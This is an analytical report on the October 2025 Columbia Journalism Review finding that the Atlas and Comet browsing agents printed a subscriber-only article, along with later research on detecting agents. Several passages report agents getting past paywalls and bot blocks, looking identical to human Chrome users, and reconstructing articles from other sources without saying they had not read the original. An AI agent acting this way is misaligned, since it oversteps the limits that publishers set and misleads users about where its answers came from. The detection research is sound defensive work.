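# How OpenAI's Atlas browser retrieved a paywalled news article (October 2025)

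## What the Columbia Journalism Review tested and found

In October 2025, two web browsers with built-in AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, retrieved the full text of a nine-thousand-word, subscriber-only article from *MIT Technology Review*. The two companies' ordinary chatbots could not open it when given the same request. Aisvarya Chandrasekar and Klaudia Jaźwińska of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism published the finding on 30 October in the Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025).

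OpenAI had released Atlas nine days earlier, on 21 October, for macOS, with versions for Windows and phones to follow. In most respects it was a conventional browser. It ran on Chromium, the open-source engine inside Google's Chrome, according to Axios's *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025), and new users could import bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history from their previous browser. Unlike a conventional browser, it had ChatGPT beside the page, where it could read what was on the screen and answer questions about it. This feature was available on the free plan too, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025).

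Customers on the Plus, Pro and Business plans also got a preview of agent mode, in which ChatGPT took control of the browser to carry out a task. In OpenAI's example, a user planning a dinner party gives ChatGPT a recipe, and it finds a grocery store, adds the ingredients to a cart and orders them. For the BBC's *ChatGPT's new browser has potential, if you're willing to pay*, a reporter asked Atlas to book a train and was told that only paying customers could have this done. An AI system that operates a web browser for a user, opening and reading pages, clicking and typing, is called a browsing agent. Comet and Microsoft's Edge browser, in its Copilot mode, also had one.

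Publishers had designed their defences for crawlers, an older kind of automated program that fetches web pages in bulk for a search index or for training data. A crawler normally identifies itself when it requests a page, and a website can state in a file named robots.txt which crawlers may fetch which pages. Following the file is voluntary, but many publishers use it to tell particular AI companies' crawlers to stay out.

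A paywall, by contrast, is meant to stop human readers who have not paid. Some sites send the whole article to the browser and cover it with a request to subscribe (an overlay paywall), while others withhold the text until they have verified the reader's subscription (a server-side paywall). *MIT Technology Review* used an overlay. The article therefore had two barriers, one against automated programs that identify themselves and one against people without a subscription, and Atlas and Comet got past both.

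### One article, four attempts

Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska asked Atlas and Comet for the full text of the article, and both provided it. They gave the same prompt to the standard ChatGPT and Perplexity interfaces, and both responded that they could not access the article because the magazine had blocked the companies' crawlers.

The test compared a browser and a chatbot from each of two companies, Atlas with ChatGPT and Comet with Perplexity, using the same article and prompt throughout. Within each pair, only the product and its route to the page differed. According to Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska, the chatbots depended on automated visitors that the magazine could recognise and turn away, whereas the browsers loaded the page much as a reader's copy of Chrome would. The browsers' success therefore rules out two simpler explanations for the chatbots' failure: that AI software in general could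 not reach the article, and that a company-wide rule against handing over long copyrighted texts stopped them. Such a rule would have stopped the browsers too.

The comparison does not isolate every difference between the browsers and the chatbots. A browser and a chatbot from the same company may run on different models or under different instructions, and Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska give no details of either. They offer two reasons for the browsers' success, the agent's resemblance to an ordinary Chrome user and the overlay paywall, but the four attempts cannot show how much each contributed. Finding out would take at least two more trials: a browsing agent without a subscription facing a server-side paywall, and a standard chatbot facing an overlay paywall on a site that had not blocked its crawler. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska explain how server-side paywalls withhold the text but do not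 describe testing one.

The chatbots' messages may also be wrong, because a chatbot generates its account of why it failed in the same way as any other text. The magazine's robots.txt file or server records would be better evidence of a block, but Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska don't mention checking either. Their explanation is still the most natural one, because both companies' chatbots failed and their messages gave the same cause.

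### How much one retrieval can support

One success is enough to show that a browsing agent can fetch a subscriber-only article, and here there were two, with products from competing companies. The length of the text also supports the finding. A model without access to the page might produce a summary or a few remembered passages, but it is unlikely to produce nine thousand words that two journalists would take for the original.

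There is almost no published evidence of how often this happened. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska name one retrieved text. They give no number of runs, full prompts or success rate, so a reader cannot tell whether Atlas retrieved the article on the first request or the tenth, or whether it would have retrieved a second one from the same magazine. They do not describe comparing the output with the original line by line. They also do not state outright that the browsers were logged out of any *MIT Technology Review* account, although their explanation, that the agent reads text the overlay hides from people, makes sense only if the browsers were logged out. This matters a good deal because Atlas could work inside sites where the user had already logged in, and retrieving an article through a subscriber's account would be much less surprising.

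The prompt is quoted only in later coverage, not in the body of the original report. Two Indian write-ups, Madhyamam's *AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas and Comet can bypass paywalls* and The Mainstream's *AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet reportedly bypass paywalls*, give it as "print the text of this article". If the quotation is right, the request was plain, with no trick. It would also fit a test in which the page was already open and the agent only had to read what the browser had loaded. But the chatbots must also have received a link or a title, or "this article" would have referred to nothing.

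In its launch announcement, OpenAI listed some of the agent's safeguards. It said the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as those of banks, to make sure the user was watching. None of the listed safeguards concerned subscriber-only text or barred the agent from printing an article in a chat window.

### An attempt that failed

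Gadgets 360, the technology site of the Indian broadcaster NDTV, covered the finding days later in a 3 November article by Akash Dutta. According to the article's summary in NDTV's *Ai Browser* listing, Gadgets 360's own tests "couldn't replicate the issue". The summary does not specify the browser, the websites or the number of attempts.

The Mainstream's write-up gives a fuller description, probably of the same attempt, but credits it only to "another publication". These testers used Comet, with similar prompts and websites from the original report, and Comet refused to share any paywalled information. The timing and content suggest that this was the Gadgets 360 test. If so, the failed repetition was done with Comet, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the Atlas result. The testers may have chosen Comet because its agent was open to every user, while agent mode in Atlas required a paid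 plan and a Mac. MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall* attributes the story of the refusal to Madhyamam, but Madhyamam's article does not mention Gadgets 360, so this version adds no independent support.

The October retrieval could still have happened even though the November request was refused. Several differences between the two occasions could explain the different results.

Perplexity may have changed Comet in the few days between the two tests, though the coverage of them documents no update. AI companies revise such products constantly, and OpenAI had called agent mode "an early experience" and promised frequent updates. OpenAI had also responded to paywall circumvention in a different product, withdrawing an earlier ChatGPT browsing feature after users got round some publishers' paywalls with it, The Decoder reported. OpenAI presented the withdrawal as protection for content owners,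 but The Decoder's writer thought it had more to do with protecting OpenAI's reputation.

The website may have changed instead. An article had just named *MIT Technology Review* while describing a hole in its paywall. If the magazine then moved to a server-side paywall, Comet would have found no text to print. But the testers reportedly met a refusal, which sounds more like the agent declining than finding an empty page. This is weak evidence, because it rests on one verb in a second-hand account.

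Alternatively, the testers may have tried other sites. The original report also names *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg as examples of publishers whose server-side paywalls do not release the text without a login. If the "websites mentioned" included these, Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska's explanation predicts a refusal there, and the two results do not conflict.

Chance could also explain the different results, because language models do not always respond to the same prompt in the same way. If Comet complied with such requests half the time, two testers making one attempt each would get opposite results in half of all cases, even with no change to the browser or the site. Browsing agents were erratic in other tasks as well. Bloomberg's *AI Browsers Aren't Smart Enough Yet to Take Over the Internet* (2025) describes a month of testing Atlas, Comet and similar products, in which reporters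 found occasional bugs and failures on seemingly straightforward requests. They were not testing paywalls, so their finding makes chance more plausible without showing that it was at work here.

The Mainstream also suggests that the Columbia researchers used more advanced, undisclosed prompting techniques. This fits poorly with the one prompt that the same write-up quotes, which is very simple. Still, small differences in wording can change what a model does, so nobody can rule this out without the full prompts from both tests. The published evidence is not strong enough to settle on any one of these explanations. A few dozen attempts on a single day, with the browser version noted and a copy saved of what the site sent, would have largely settled the question.

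Other independent tests are hard to find. ThreatCluster's *Thehackernews AI Browsers Exploit Publisher Vulnerabilities*, a machine-made summary of security news, mentions an analysis in which four AI browsers got past publishers' paywalls. It doesn't name the browsers or publishers or explain the method, so it suggests at most that someone else looked into this. Madhyamam and MediaPost repeat the Columbia finding but report no new trial, so the finding still rests on one observation for each browser.

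### What became of Atlas

Nobody can now repeat the test on Atlas itself, because OpenAI shut the browser down on 9 August 2026, less than ten months after its launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* had announced the retirement on 9 July.

OpenAI and the press did not mention paywalls when explaining the closure of Atlas. The announcement was mainly about ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer office tasks, and OpenAI said its new browsing features built on what it had learned from Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) describes the closure as part of a consolidation in which OpenAI merged ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and Atlas into a single desktop application and cut side projects. Engadget's *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app* (2026) makes a similar case but emphasizes how much of Atlas survived.

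OpenAI moved Atlas's functions mainly into the ChatGPT desktop application and the ChatGPT extension for Google Chrome. The desktop application, for both Windows and Mac, gained a built-in browser. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* says this browser supports multiple tabs, downloads and logging in to accounts. The Chrome extension gained a sidebar where users who grant permission can ask about the page on screen and start longer tasks. The Next Web also reported a separate cloud browser that lets agents complete tasks on OpenAI's servers.

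OpenAI extended the Chrome version again in October 2026, so that ChatGPT can now draw on a user's open tabs. *ChatGPT can now do more in Google Chrome* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI's demonstration, in which ChatGPT went through sofa listings in several tabs and compiled the best options. *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* (Rijo, 2026) explains that ChatGPT can fill in forms, send messages and download files in open tabs in Work mode, but only reads them in Chat mode, which is all the 2025 test required. Agent mode in Atlas was a preview for paying customers on one operating system, but OpenAI now offers the desktop application, with Work mode, on every plan, including the free one.

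## How the agent reached the text, and why sites could not tell it from a reader

When a browser opens an article, it sends a request to the publisher's server, which determines what to send back. *MIT Technology Review* checked both the software making the request and the reader's subscription. Atlas passed the software check because it looked like Chrome. The subscription check didn't protect the text because it used an overlay, which appeared after the text had already reached the browser.

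### The name in the request

A web request normally carries a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software. When someone gives the standard ChatGPT a link, OpenAI's servers make a user-initiated fetch, a page request prompted by that person's question, and the string includes the name ChatGPT-User. Perplexity's equivalent can carry the name PerplexityBot, according to Digiday's *WTF is headless browsing, and how are AI agents fueling it?* A publisher can list such names in robots.txt, or go further and set its server to return an error to any request that carries them. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) left the standard ChatGPT and Perplexity out of their tests of browsing agents because both typically fetched pages with bare requests that ran none of the page's scripts, which made them "trivial to detect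 or block".

Atlas did not identify itself to sites by name. On the day it launched, the programmer Simon Willison looked up its user-agent string and found it identical to the one he got from the latest Chrome on a Mac. The match may not have been meant as a disguise. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that an agent built on Chromium may present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. Either way, a publisher filtering by that string could not block Atlas without also blocking people using Chrome.

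The network address did not help sites identify the agent either. Agents that run on a company's servers often connect from data-centre addresses, which a site can treat with suspicion. Atlas ran on the user's own computer, so its requests came from the same home or office connection as the user's other browsing. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, told site owners in its profile *ChatGPT Atlas* to expect "human-like sessions from residential IPs". Digiday reported that the data marketplace TollBit had described the same pattern in Comet in September 2025, before Atlas existed.

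Blocking Atlas by its user-agent string would also have blocked Chrome on the Mac, and blocking it by IP address would have cut off the customer's own connection. The Columbia Journalism Review likewise noted that blocking these browsers might also keep out human readers.

Even a site that recognised Atlas could not have told whether the user or the agent was controlling it. Cirlig and Abu Daula (2025), in *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet*, a technical comparison published by HUMAN, trace this to the browser's design. OpenAI ran the agent in a separate process from the Chromium engine that loaded the pages. The engine received commands through an intermediate layer and did not distinguish the user's from the agent's, so both looked the same to the site.

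The agent left a trace that sites could log, so the Columbia report slightly overstates the case when it calls the agent "indistinguishable" from a person using Chrome. When the agent took over a tab, Atlas fetched the site's icon to draw a small preview of the page in its chat panel. Cirlig and Abu Daula found that this request carried a user-agent string containing "ChatGPT Atlas". A publisher searching its logs for that string could have learnt that an agent had been active. But the icon request was separate from the request for the article, and OpenAI could have changed it in any update.

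### What the site sends, with and without a subscription

A reader without a subscription who opens an article behind an overlay paywall sees a subscription prompt, but the article is in the page underneath, where software that reads the page's contents can find it. *National Geographic* and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* also used this type of paywall, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Not every browsing agent would find the text. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguishes agents that parse a page's underlying structure from agents that work from screenshots, and notes that some do both. An agent that used only screenshots would see the same box as a person. Atlas's agent could read both a page's raw code and the version the browser had assembled from it, according to Cirlig and Abu Daula. OpenAI also told site owners, in guidance that Willison quotes, that Atlas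 interpreted pages with the help of ARIA tags, the labels that describe buttons and menus to blind people's screen readers. These sources do not record what Atlas did with the nine-thousand-word article, but they do show that the agent was not limited to what a person could see.

An overlay is therefore hardly a barrier to software, and against AI companies *MIT Technology Review* was relying almost entirely on the identity check.

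A server-side paywall, such as *The Wall Street Journal*'s or Bloomberg's, sends a reader without a subscription only a headline, perhaps the opening sentences, and a login form. The agent receives the same page, which contains no hidden text for it to read. Looking like Chrome doesn't help the agent here, because the site sends the same fragment to any Chrome user without a subscription.

If the reader subscribes and has logged in, the server recognises the session, usually by a cookie (a small file the site stores in the browser), and sends the full article. An agent working in that browser can then read, summarise or copy it. Atlas also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent used no existing cookies and logged in to no accounts without the user's specific approval, so it had the same access as a reader without a subscription.

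When an agent works in a subscriber's logged-in browser, the paywall has done its job, because somebody has paid. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, write that agents now reach paywalled material in several ways, including by controlling a browser that is already logged in. They argue that people entitled to read something should ordinarily be free to send an agent to read it. A publisher may well object to what happens to the text afterwards, but a stricter paywall can't prevent it, because the agent in the subscriber's browser passes any check that the subscriber passes.

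### Why publishers use overlays

The weakness of overlays was already known, and exploiting it does not require AI. In *Fix Search-related JavaScript problems*, a guide for web developers, Google warns that an overlay "isn't a reliable way to limit access to the content" and advises sites to send the full text only after confirming the subscription.

Publishers use overlays anyway largely because of search traffic. Google can index only what its crawler, Googlebot, can reach, so a publisher that wants people to find its subscriber-only articles through search has to let Googlebot read them. An overlay allows this with no extra work, because every visitor initially gets the same content, as the marketing news site PPC Land notes.

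A publisher with a server-side paywall has to send Googlebot text that it withholds from most people. This resembles cloaking, a spam technique in which a site shows a search engine one thing and its visitors another. Google therefore asks publishers to label the paywalled part of a page in the page's code, using a format set out in its *Structured data for subscription and paywalled content (CreativeWork)*. When Google introduced the labels in 2017, it warned that it might mistake an unlabeled paywall for cloaking and remove the pages from search results.

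A publisher can have a server-side paywall and still appear in search, but it takes more work. The server must check each reader's subscription before sending the article. It must also verify that a visitor claiming to be Googlebot is genuine, since any program can put Googlebot's name in its user-agent string. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, expects switching to a server-side paywall to be costly and technically difficult, especially for small publishers. An agency's opinion is weak evidence on cost, though it is consistent with the amount of work involved.

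Moving the paywall check to the server has a second possible drawback, but only if the publisher also reduces free access. Many sites let non-subscribers read a few articles a month before the paywall appears, and Google's *Flexible Sampling general guidance* suggests between six and ten for most daily news publishers. In experiments with publishers, Google found that readers' satisfaction fell significantly once paywalls appeared more than 10% of the time, and that restricting access could unintentionally affect an article's search ranking. A publisher could avoid these effects by keeping the same free allowance when it moves the check. The agent could then still read whatever the allowance covered, as any visitor could.

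### Telling agents from people by other signs

A publisher that keeps its overlay needs another way to recognise an agent. To test whether one exists, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria built a website that recorded its visitors' browser settings and actions. They sent seven browsing agents to it: Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, Manus, Browser Use, Skyvern and ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product that ran on the company's servers. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, split between booking a flight, shopping for keyboards and replying to a forum thread. Fifty-six undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers.

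The researchers then trained a classifier, FP-Agent, to sort the visits into eight classes, one for each agent and one for humans. They measured its success with the F1 score, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) as F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). For Atlas, precision is the share of visits labelled "Atlas" that came from Atlas, and recall is the share of Atlas visits that received that label. A perfect classifier scores 1, and low precision or low recall lowers the score.

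FP-Agent scored 0.82 using only browser characteristics such as screen resolution, fonts and time zone. Most of its errors came from Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which produced identical characteristics on the same Mac. The classifier did not confuse agents with people, but the students used their own, varied machines. Wang and colleagues caution that agents and people could share characteristics in practice. An agent that runs in the user's own browser would probably do so, so 0.82 may overstate how well the method works.

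The score from typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour was 0.999. The agents did not try to act like people. Every agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to each spot it clicked instead of moving across the page. Atlas entered text by triggering a paste, without pressing any keys, whereas the students averaged 120 milliseconds between keystrokes. The agents also scrolled in jumps.

The same researchers tested Cloudflare's free controls for blocking AI bots, which publishers can already switch on. Fayolle and colleagues report that 22.7% of websites used Cloudflare's services as of May 2026. The controls fully stopped only Manus, and Atlas completed its tasks without triggering a rule. Cloudflare did block some requests connected with Claude and Comet, but they came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, not from the browsers doing the tasks. Manus was in Cloudflare's directory of verified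 bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it from how it identified itself. The test covered only the free plan, and Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

When Wang and colleagues trained FP-Agent's classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its near-perfect behaviour-only score fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for flight booking. Adding browser characteristics kept the score between 0.93 and 0.97. The low behaviour-only scores may slightly understate the classifier's value to publishers, since they count mistaking Atlas for Comet as an error, which would not matter to a publisher that wants to block every agent. However, the classifier was trained on only these seven agents, and its human data came only from undergraduates.

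An agent is harder to detect when it reads an article than when it does any of the three tasks. Reading involves no forms and little or no typing, so many of the most informative signals are missing. If a person opens the article and then asks the assistant beside the page to print it, the site has no agent behaviour to observe, because the person made every click and scroll it records.

Detecting an agent also takes time. FP-Agent's behavioural score levelled off after about three minutes of activity, and its combined score after about one. A site with an overlay paywall sends the whole article in its first response, so the agent would have the text before a classifier had enough data to identify it. The publisher could hold the article back until the check was complete, but then every human reader would have to wait as well.

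Fayolle and colleagues identified agents without relying on behaviour, which is more promising for detecting an agent that only reads. They tested six agents, not including Atlas, using the network address, the opening message of the encrypted connection, and the characteristics of the browser. All three combined gave an F1 score of 0.993. The browser characteristics alone scored 0.93, but a site collects most of those with a script that runs after the page has loaded. The network address and opening message, which are available before then, scored 0.79 together. The difficult cases for these two signals were agents running on the researchers' own machines, which shared the user's address and often the browser's way of opening a connection. The human visits came from just two Linux laptops, and the researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other systems.

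HUMAN says its product detects Atlas in live traffic. That may be true, but the company was selling the product, and its profile of Atlas gives no error rates. The two academic studies provide good evidence that sites can recognise today's agents under controlled conditions, but neither shows that a news site could have recognised Atlas before sending it an article.

### Signed requests

If agents identified themselves in a way that nobody could fake, sites would not need to guess. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, have drafted a scheme for this called Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign their requests. An agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. For each request, the agent uses the private key to sign the site's name and the signature's creation and expiry times. It usually adds the web address of the public key. The site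 fetches that key and checks the signature against it.

If the two match, the request came from someone who holds the private key. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, but a copied signature is of little use because it is valid for one site and for a limited time, which Meunier and Major recommend keeping to 24 hours or less. A site can also require a fresh random number in each signature, so that nobody can reuse one.

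OpenAI was signing requests before it released Atlas. In August 2025 Willison examined one from ChatGPT Agent and found an ordinary Chrome user-agent string with a Web Bot Auth signature. The company's current cloud browser, part of ChatGPT Work, also signs its requests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, and Cloudflare and several other security services verify the signatures automatically. A publisher can therefore recognise this browser and refuse it, even if the article is behind an overlay. When the cloud browser launched, it could not sign in to websites, so it could not use a subscriber's account. OpenAI's allowlisting instructions do not cover browsing on the user's own machine.

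According to HUMAN Security, Atlas had no public signed identity. Wang and colleagues also list Atlas and Comet among the agents that did not take part in Web Bot Auth, but they cite HUMAN for this, so they do not confirm it independently. OpenAI may have had a practical reason, since a company can guard a private key much more easily on its own servers than on every customer's computer.

The signature scheme could not expose Atlas. A valid signature shows that a request came from a particular operator's agent, but people's browsers don't sign their requests, so a missing signature doesn't distinguish an agent from a person. A site that required signatures from every visitor would turn away its human readers along with Atlas. Meunier and Major acknowledge this limit, writing that for an agent that wishes to stay unidentified the scheme is "not the right choice of protocol". A working group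 of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, approved the draft as its own document on 1 September 2026, according to the history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft is not yet a finished standard, and finishing it would not oblige any agent to sign.

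## What the agent did with publishers that are suing OpenAI

Although Atlas could load a news page much as any Chrome user could, Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska report in the same Columbia Journalism Review article that its agent "seems to avoid reading content from media companies" that were suing OpenAI. They did not observe this in Comet. Atlas tried to satisfy their requests without using the publisher's page, rather than refusing them.

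The two reported cases involve an article from the technology magazine *PCMag* and one from *The New York Times*. The *Times* sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, and *PCMag*'s owner, Ziff Davis, did so in April 2025.

### Two requests, two workarounds

When asked to summarize the *PCMag* article, the agent collected tweets about it, copies republished by other outlets, citations in other publications and related coverage. It combined these into a summary of the article.

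When asked for the *Times* article, the agent summarized what *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post*, Reuters and the Associated Press had reported on the subject instead of trying to reconstruct the article. All but Reuters had licensing agreements with OpenAI. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, lists OpenAI deals for the other three, but only Meta and Microsoft deals for Reuters. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Browser Bot Seems to Avoid New York Times Links* also names Reuters as the one without an agreement.

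The first workaround predates Atlas. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska credit Henk van Ess, an expert in online research, with documenting in July 2025 that AI agents could reverse-engineer an article from "digital breadcrumbs". Tom's Guide's *AI chatbots are changing how we access paywalled news* dates his test to June, so he may have run it a month before publishing. According to that article, van Ess asked chatbots, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, about articles from leading paywalled publications. They produced accurate summaries in up to half of the cases, mostly when other people had already discussed or excerpted the article online.

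### What the publisher loses and what the user gets

In both Atlas cases, the publisher lost a reader's visit. The user still got as much of *PCMag*'s reporting as the agent could find. *PCMag* could have done little on its own site to prevent this, because the agent took the text from other sites and a server-side paywall protects only the publisher's own copy.

The *Times* arguably lost more, because the user read its competitors instead. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska call this a "catch-22" because a publisher that keeps the agent out may only send the reader to someone else's coverage. The publisher may not even find out, since an agent that never opens the page leaves no visit in the site's logs, and the detection methods that researchers have tested would not work without one. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* says that, more broadly,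 publishers have little control over how AI tools summarize their coverage and cannot see who is reading it.

A summary reconstructed from other sources can attribute to *PCMag* something that appeared only in a tweet or a follow-up story. At least half of Van Ess's cases did not yield an accurate summary, which suggests that this method often fails. Tom's Guide warns that the output can be vague or invented when an article has a strict paywall and no public excerpts.

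An accurate summary of other outlets' coverage can still fail to answer the request. The user missed little if the *Times* article was a routine report of an event that everyone covered, but if it was an investigation or an opinion piece, the four substitutes probably lacked whatever made the user ask for it. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska do not identify the article or describe comparing either summary with the original.

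They also don't report whether Atlas told the user that it had not read the article, or why. They name the four outlets it used instead, so those outlets were presumably visible in the answer or in the agent's browsing. But a user could not tell from a list of sources that the agent had avoided the requested page on purpose.

Asking the agent how it obtained information may not reveal the source. Press Gazette, whose archive is behind a paywall, asked ChatGPT to chart the *Telegraph*'s profits using Press Gazette's reporting. ChatGPT gave figures for most years from 2005 to 2023. When asked how it had obtained them, it answered that they came from "internal reasoning, not external retrieval". This may have been true if the figures were in its training data, but the user had no way to check.

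### Why Atlas avoided these publishers

Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska report a pattern but do not claim to know its cause. Three outlets repeated their finding without running their own tests, and the explanation changed in the retelling. Gizmodo kept most of the caution, writing that some of the agent's avoidance "appears to be connected" to the lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Atlas browser sidesteps NYT and PCMag blocks* placed more emphasis on the publishers' own blocks and described the workaround as a way to avoid both those blocks and legal risk.

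The technology site Futurism published the strongest version, *OpenAI's Browser Avoids Large Part of the Web Like the Plague*. In it, Tangermann wrote that the agent found workarounds "instead of admitting" that it was unwilling to open the articles because of the litigation. The original report doesn't establish that the agent avoided the articles for that reason or that it hid doing so. The headline's "large part of the web" is based on two named publications. Tangermann also described the *Times* article as "reconstructed", but the Columbia researchers used this description only for *PCMag*.

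A deliberate exclusion is still plausible, because a company defending a copyright case has an obvious reason to keep its product from opening the plaintiff's articles. AI companies had weighed such risks before. When OpenAI licensed the Associated Press's archive in 2023, Diakopoulos of Northwestern University told the AP, in a story carried by Fortune (2023), that a company might sign such deals "to guard against how the courts may decide".

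The *MIT Technology Review* retrieval also suggests that the lawsuits influenced the agent's behavior. According to the chatbots' messages, the magazine had also blocked OpenAI's crawler, but it is not among the plaintiffs on Press Gazette's list. Atlas printed its entire article, but avoided the *PCMag* and *Times* pages even though the researchers had asked only for a summary. General caution about copyright would have led the agent to provide the summaries and withhold the full article.

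However, this compares only one article with two, and the requests may have differed. In the first test, the page may already have been open. If the agent had to search for the *PCMag* and *Times* articles, it could have been limited to what OpenAI's search tools could reach. A publisher that sues OpenAI is also likely to block its crawlers, so its pages could be missing from the results while copies and rival coverage still appeared. The Decoder notes that the *Times* site blocked ChatGPT by default, which might have kept its pages out of a search even though Atlas could still load them. If so, the lawsuits would not have caused the agent to avoid these publishers.

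Chatbots seem to reconstruct articles whenever they cannot get the original, so a reconstruction does not by itself show that the publisher is suing OpenAI. Van Ess's examples included *The Atlantic* and the *Financial Times*, which both have licensing agreements with OpenAI.

The contrast with Comet is weaker evidence than it appears. The *Times* did not sue Perplexity until 5 December 2025, and Press Gazette lists no case by Ziff Davis against Perplexity. Even if Perplexity did steer Comet away from companies suing it, that would not have made Comet avoid these two publishers in October.

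News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, would have been a better test case because it was suing Perplexity and had a licensing agreement with OpenAI. The Columbia Journalism Review noted, when the Tow Center released its tracker of AI deals and lawsuits, that it is not unusual for a publisher to sue one AI company and license to another. If Atlas avoids publishers because they are suing OpenAI, it should open News Corp's articles and avoid those of the *Times*. Perplexity's browser, Comet, should do the reverse if it follows the same policy. Chandrasekar and Jaźwińska do not describe trying this.

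The evidence that Atlas preferred licensed outlets is even weaker. Three of the four outlets it picked had agreements with OpenAI, but so did more than a dozen other news publishers, many of them large. An agent picking four outlets at random from those covering the *Times* story would pick at least three licensed ones 31% of the time if half of those outlets had agreements, and 5% of the time if a quarter did. Nobody has published the actual share.

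A licence may also make an outlet's text easier to use, without OpenAI intending to punish anyone else. When OpenAI (2025) announced its agreement with *The Guardian*'s owner, it promised ChatGPT users "extended summaries" of the paper's reporting. ChatGPT's choice of news sources is also uneven in ways that lawsuits do not explain. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and *Marie Claire* than on the BBC, even though the BBC is not on Press Gazette's list of organisations suing OpenAI.

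Deliberate exclusion is probably still the best single explanation for what Atlas did, mainly because of the *MIT Technology Review* result. A proper test would have required repeating the requests with direct links to articles from several plaintiffs and from several publishers that block OpenAI but aren't suing it.

### What other agents do when they meet a barrier

*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence about agents that cannot reach a page. It tested 13 language models as web agents on 855 cases. Of these, 675 took place in a sandbox, an artificial web of 161 sites, where the researchers wrote 225 requests and set up each one in three ways. In the first, the page opened normally. In the second, the page was blocked but a legitimate substitute existed elsewhere. In the third, the page was blocked and the agent could find only misleading lookalikes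 or nothing. The other 180 cases replayed barriers recorded on real websites. Paywalls were one of nine types of barrier, which also included dead links, login pages, human-verification tests and server outages.

The researchers checked each agent's actions against a list of prohibited acts, including extracting text hidden behind a paywall, opening pages that robots.txt disallowed, and disguising the agent's identity. Agents could log in with details supplied by the user. What Atlas did with the *MIT Technology Review* article would have violated these rules.

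On average, agents committed at least one prohibited act in 11.0% of sandbox cases and 17.7% of real-web cases. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol had lower rates, 7.1% and 11.7%. MiniMax-3.1-Flash had the highest, 28.7% and 42.1%.

Liu and colleagues say the real-web average is higher because agents are more inclined to try to bypass a real barrier. Part of the gap may come from how they calculated the sandbox percentages. The published figures are consistent with dividing by all 675 cases, a third of which had no barrier. If agents rarely broke a rule in those cases, the average for the 450 cases with a barrier would be close to 16.5%, not far below the real-web figure.

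Liu and colleagues did not give the models the rules by default. They expected an agent to respect the restrictions that websites signal. In a separate sandbox trial, they gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash the rules and a checklist for reporting its results, and its violation rate fell from 11.0% to 8.3% (about 74 cases to 56). The trial covered only one model and does not show how much of the drop came from the rules and how much from the checklist.

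These figures do not measure a rate for Atlas, which OpenAI had shut down before the researchers recorded their real-web cases. Their agents also had tools that a browser's agent may lack, such as a command line and the ability to alter web request headers. The rates combine all nine types of barrier, so they do not measure how often an agent reads the text under an overlay. Only 20 of the 180 real-web cases involved paywalls.

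The study also helps in judging the two workarounds, because Liu and colleagues define when a substitute is acceptable. If the agent can reach an exact copy of the requested version, it must base its answer on that copy. If it can reach only another version of the same work, such as a preprint of a journal article, it may use that version as long as it declares the difference. If it can reach neither, it must give no answer and correctly report what blocked it. Each of these outcomes counts as a success unless the agent commits even one prohibited act.

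By this standard, the *Times* summary fails even if Atlas named all four outlets, because an article by someone else on the same topic is a lookalike. The *PCMag* summary could pass if it drew on a faithful syndicated copy, but not if it drew only on tweets and related coverage. When no legitimate substitute was within reach, agents reported this honestly and correctly in only 58.0% of sandbox cases and 61.2% of real-web cases. With the rules and checklist, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash improved from 68.4% to 82.7% in the sandbox.

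Under Liu and colleagues' standard, a summary based on an archived copy is a success, since the user gets the article they asked for and the agent breaks no rule. The publisher may still object, because it loses the visit and perhaps a subscription. *paywalls*, a collection of Techdirt posts by Bode, Masnick and Moody, reports that the *Times* and *The Guardian* have started blocking the Internet Archive because they fear AI companies will scrape its copies. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were also limiting the archive's access.

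## Publishers' objections, OpenAI's position and the controls that remain

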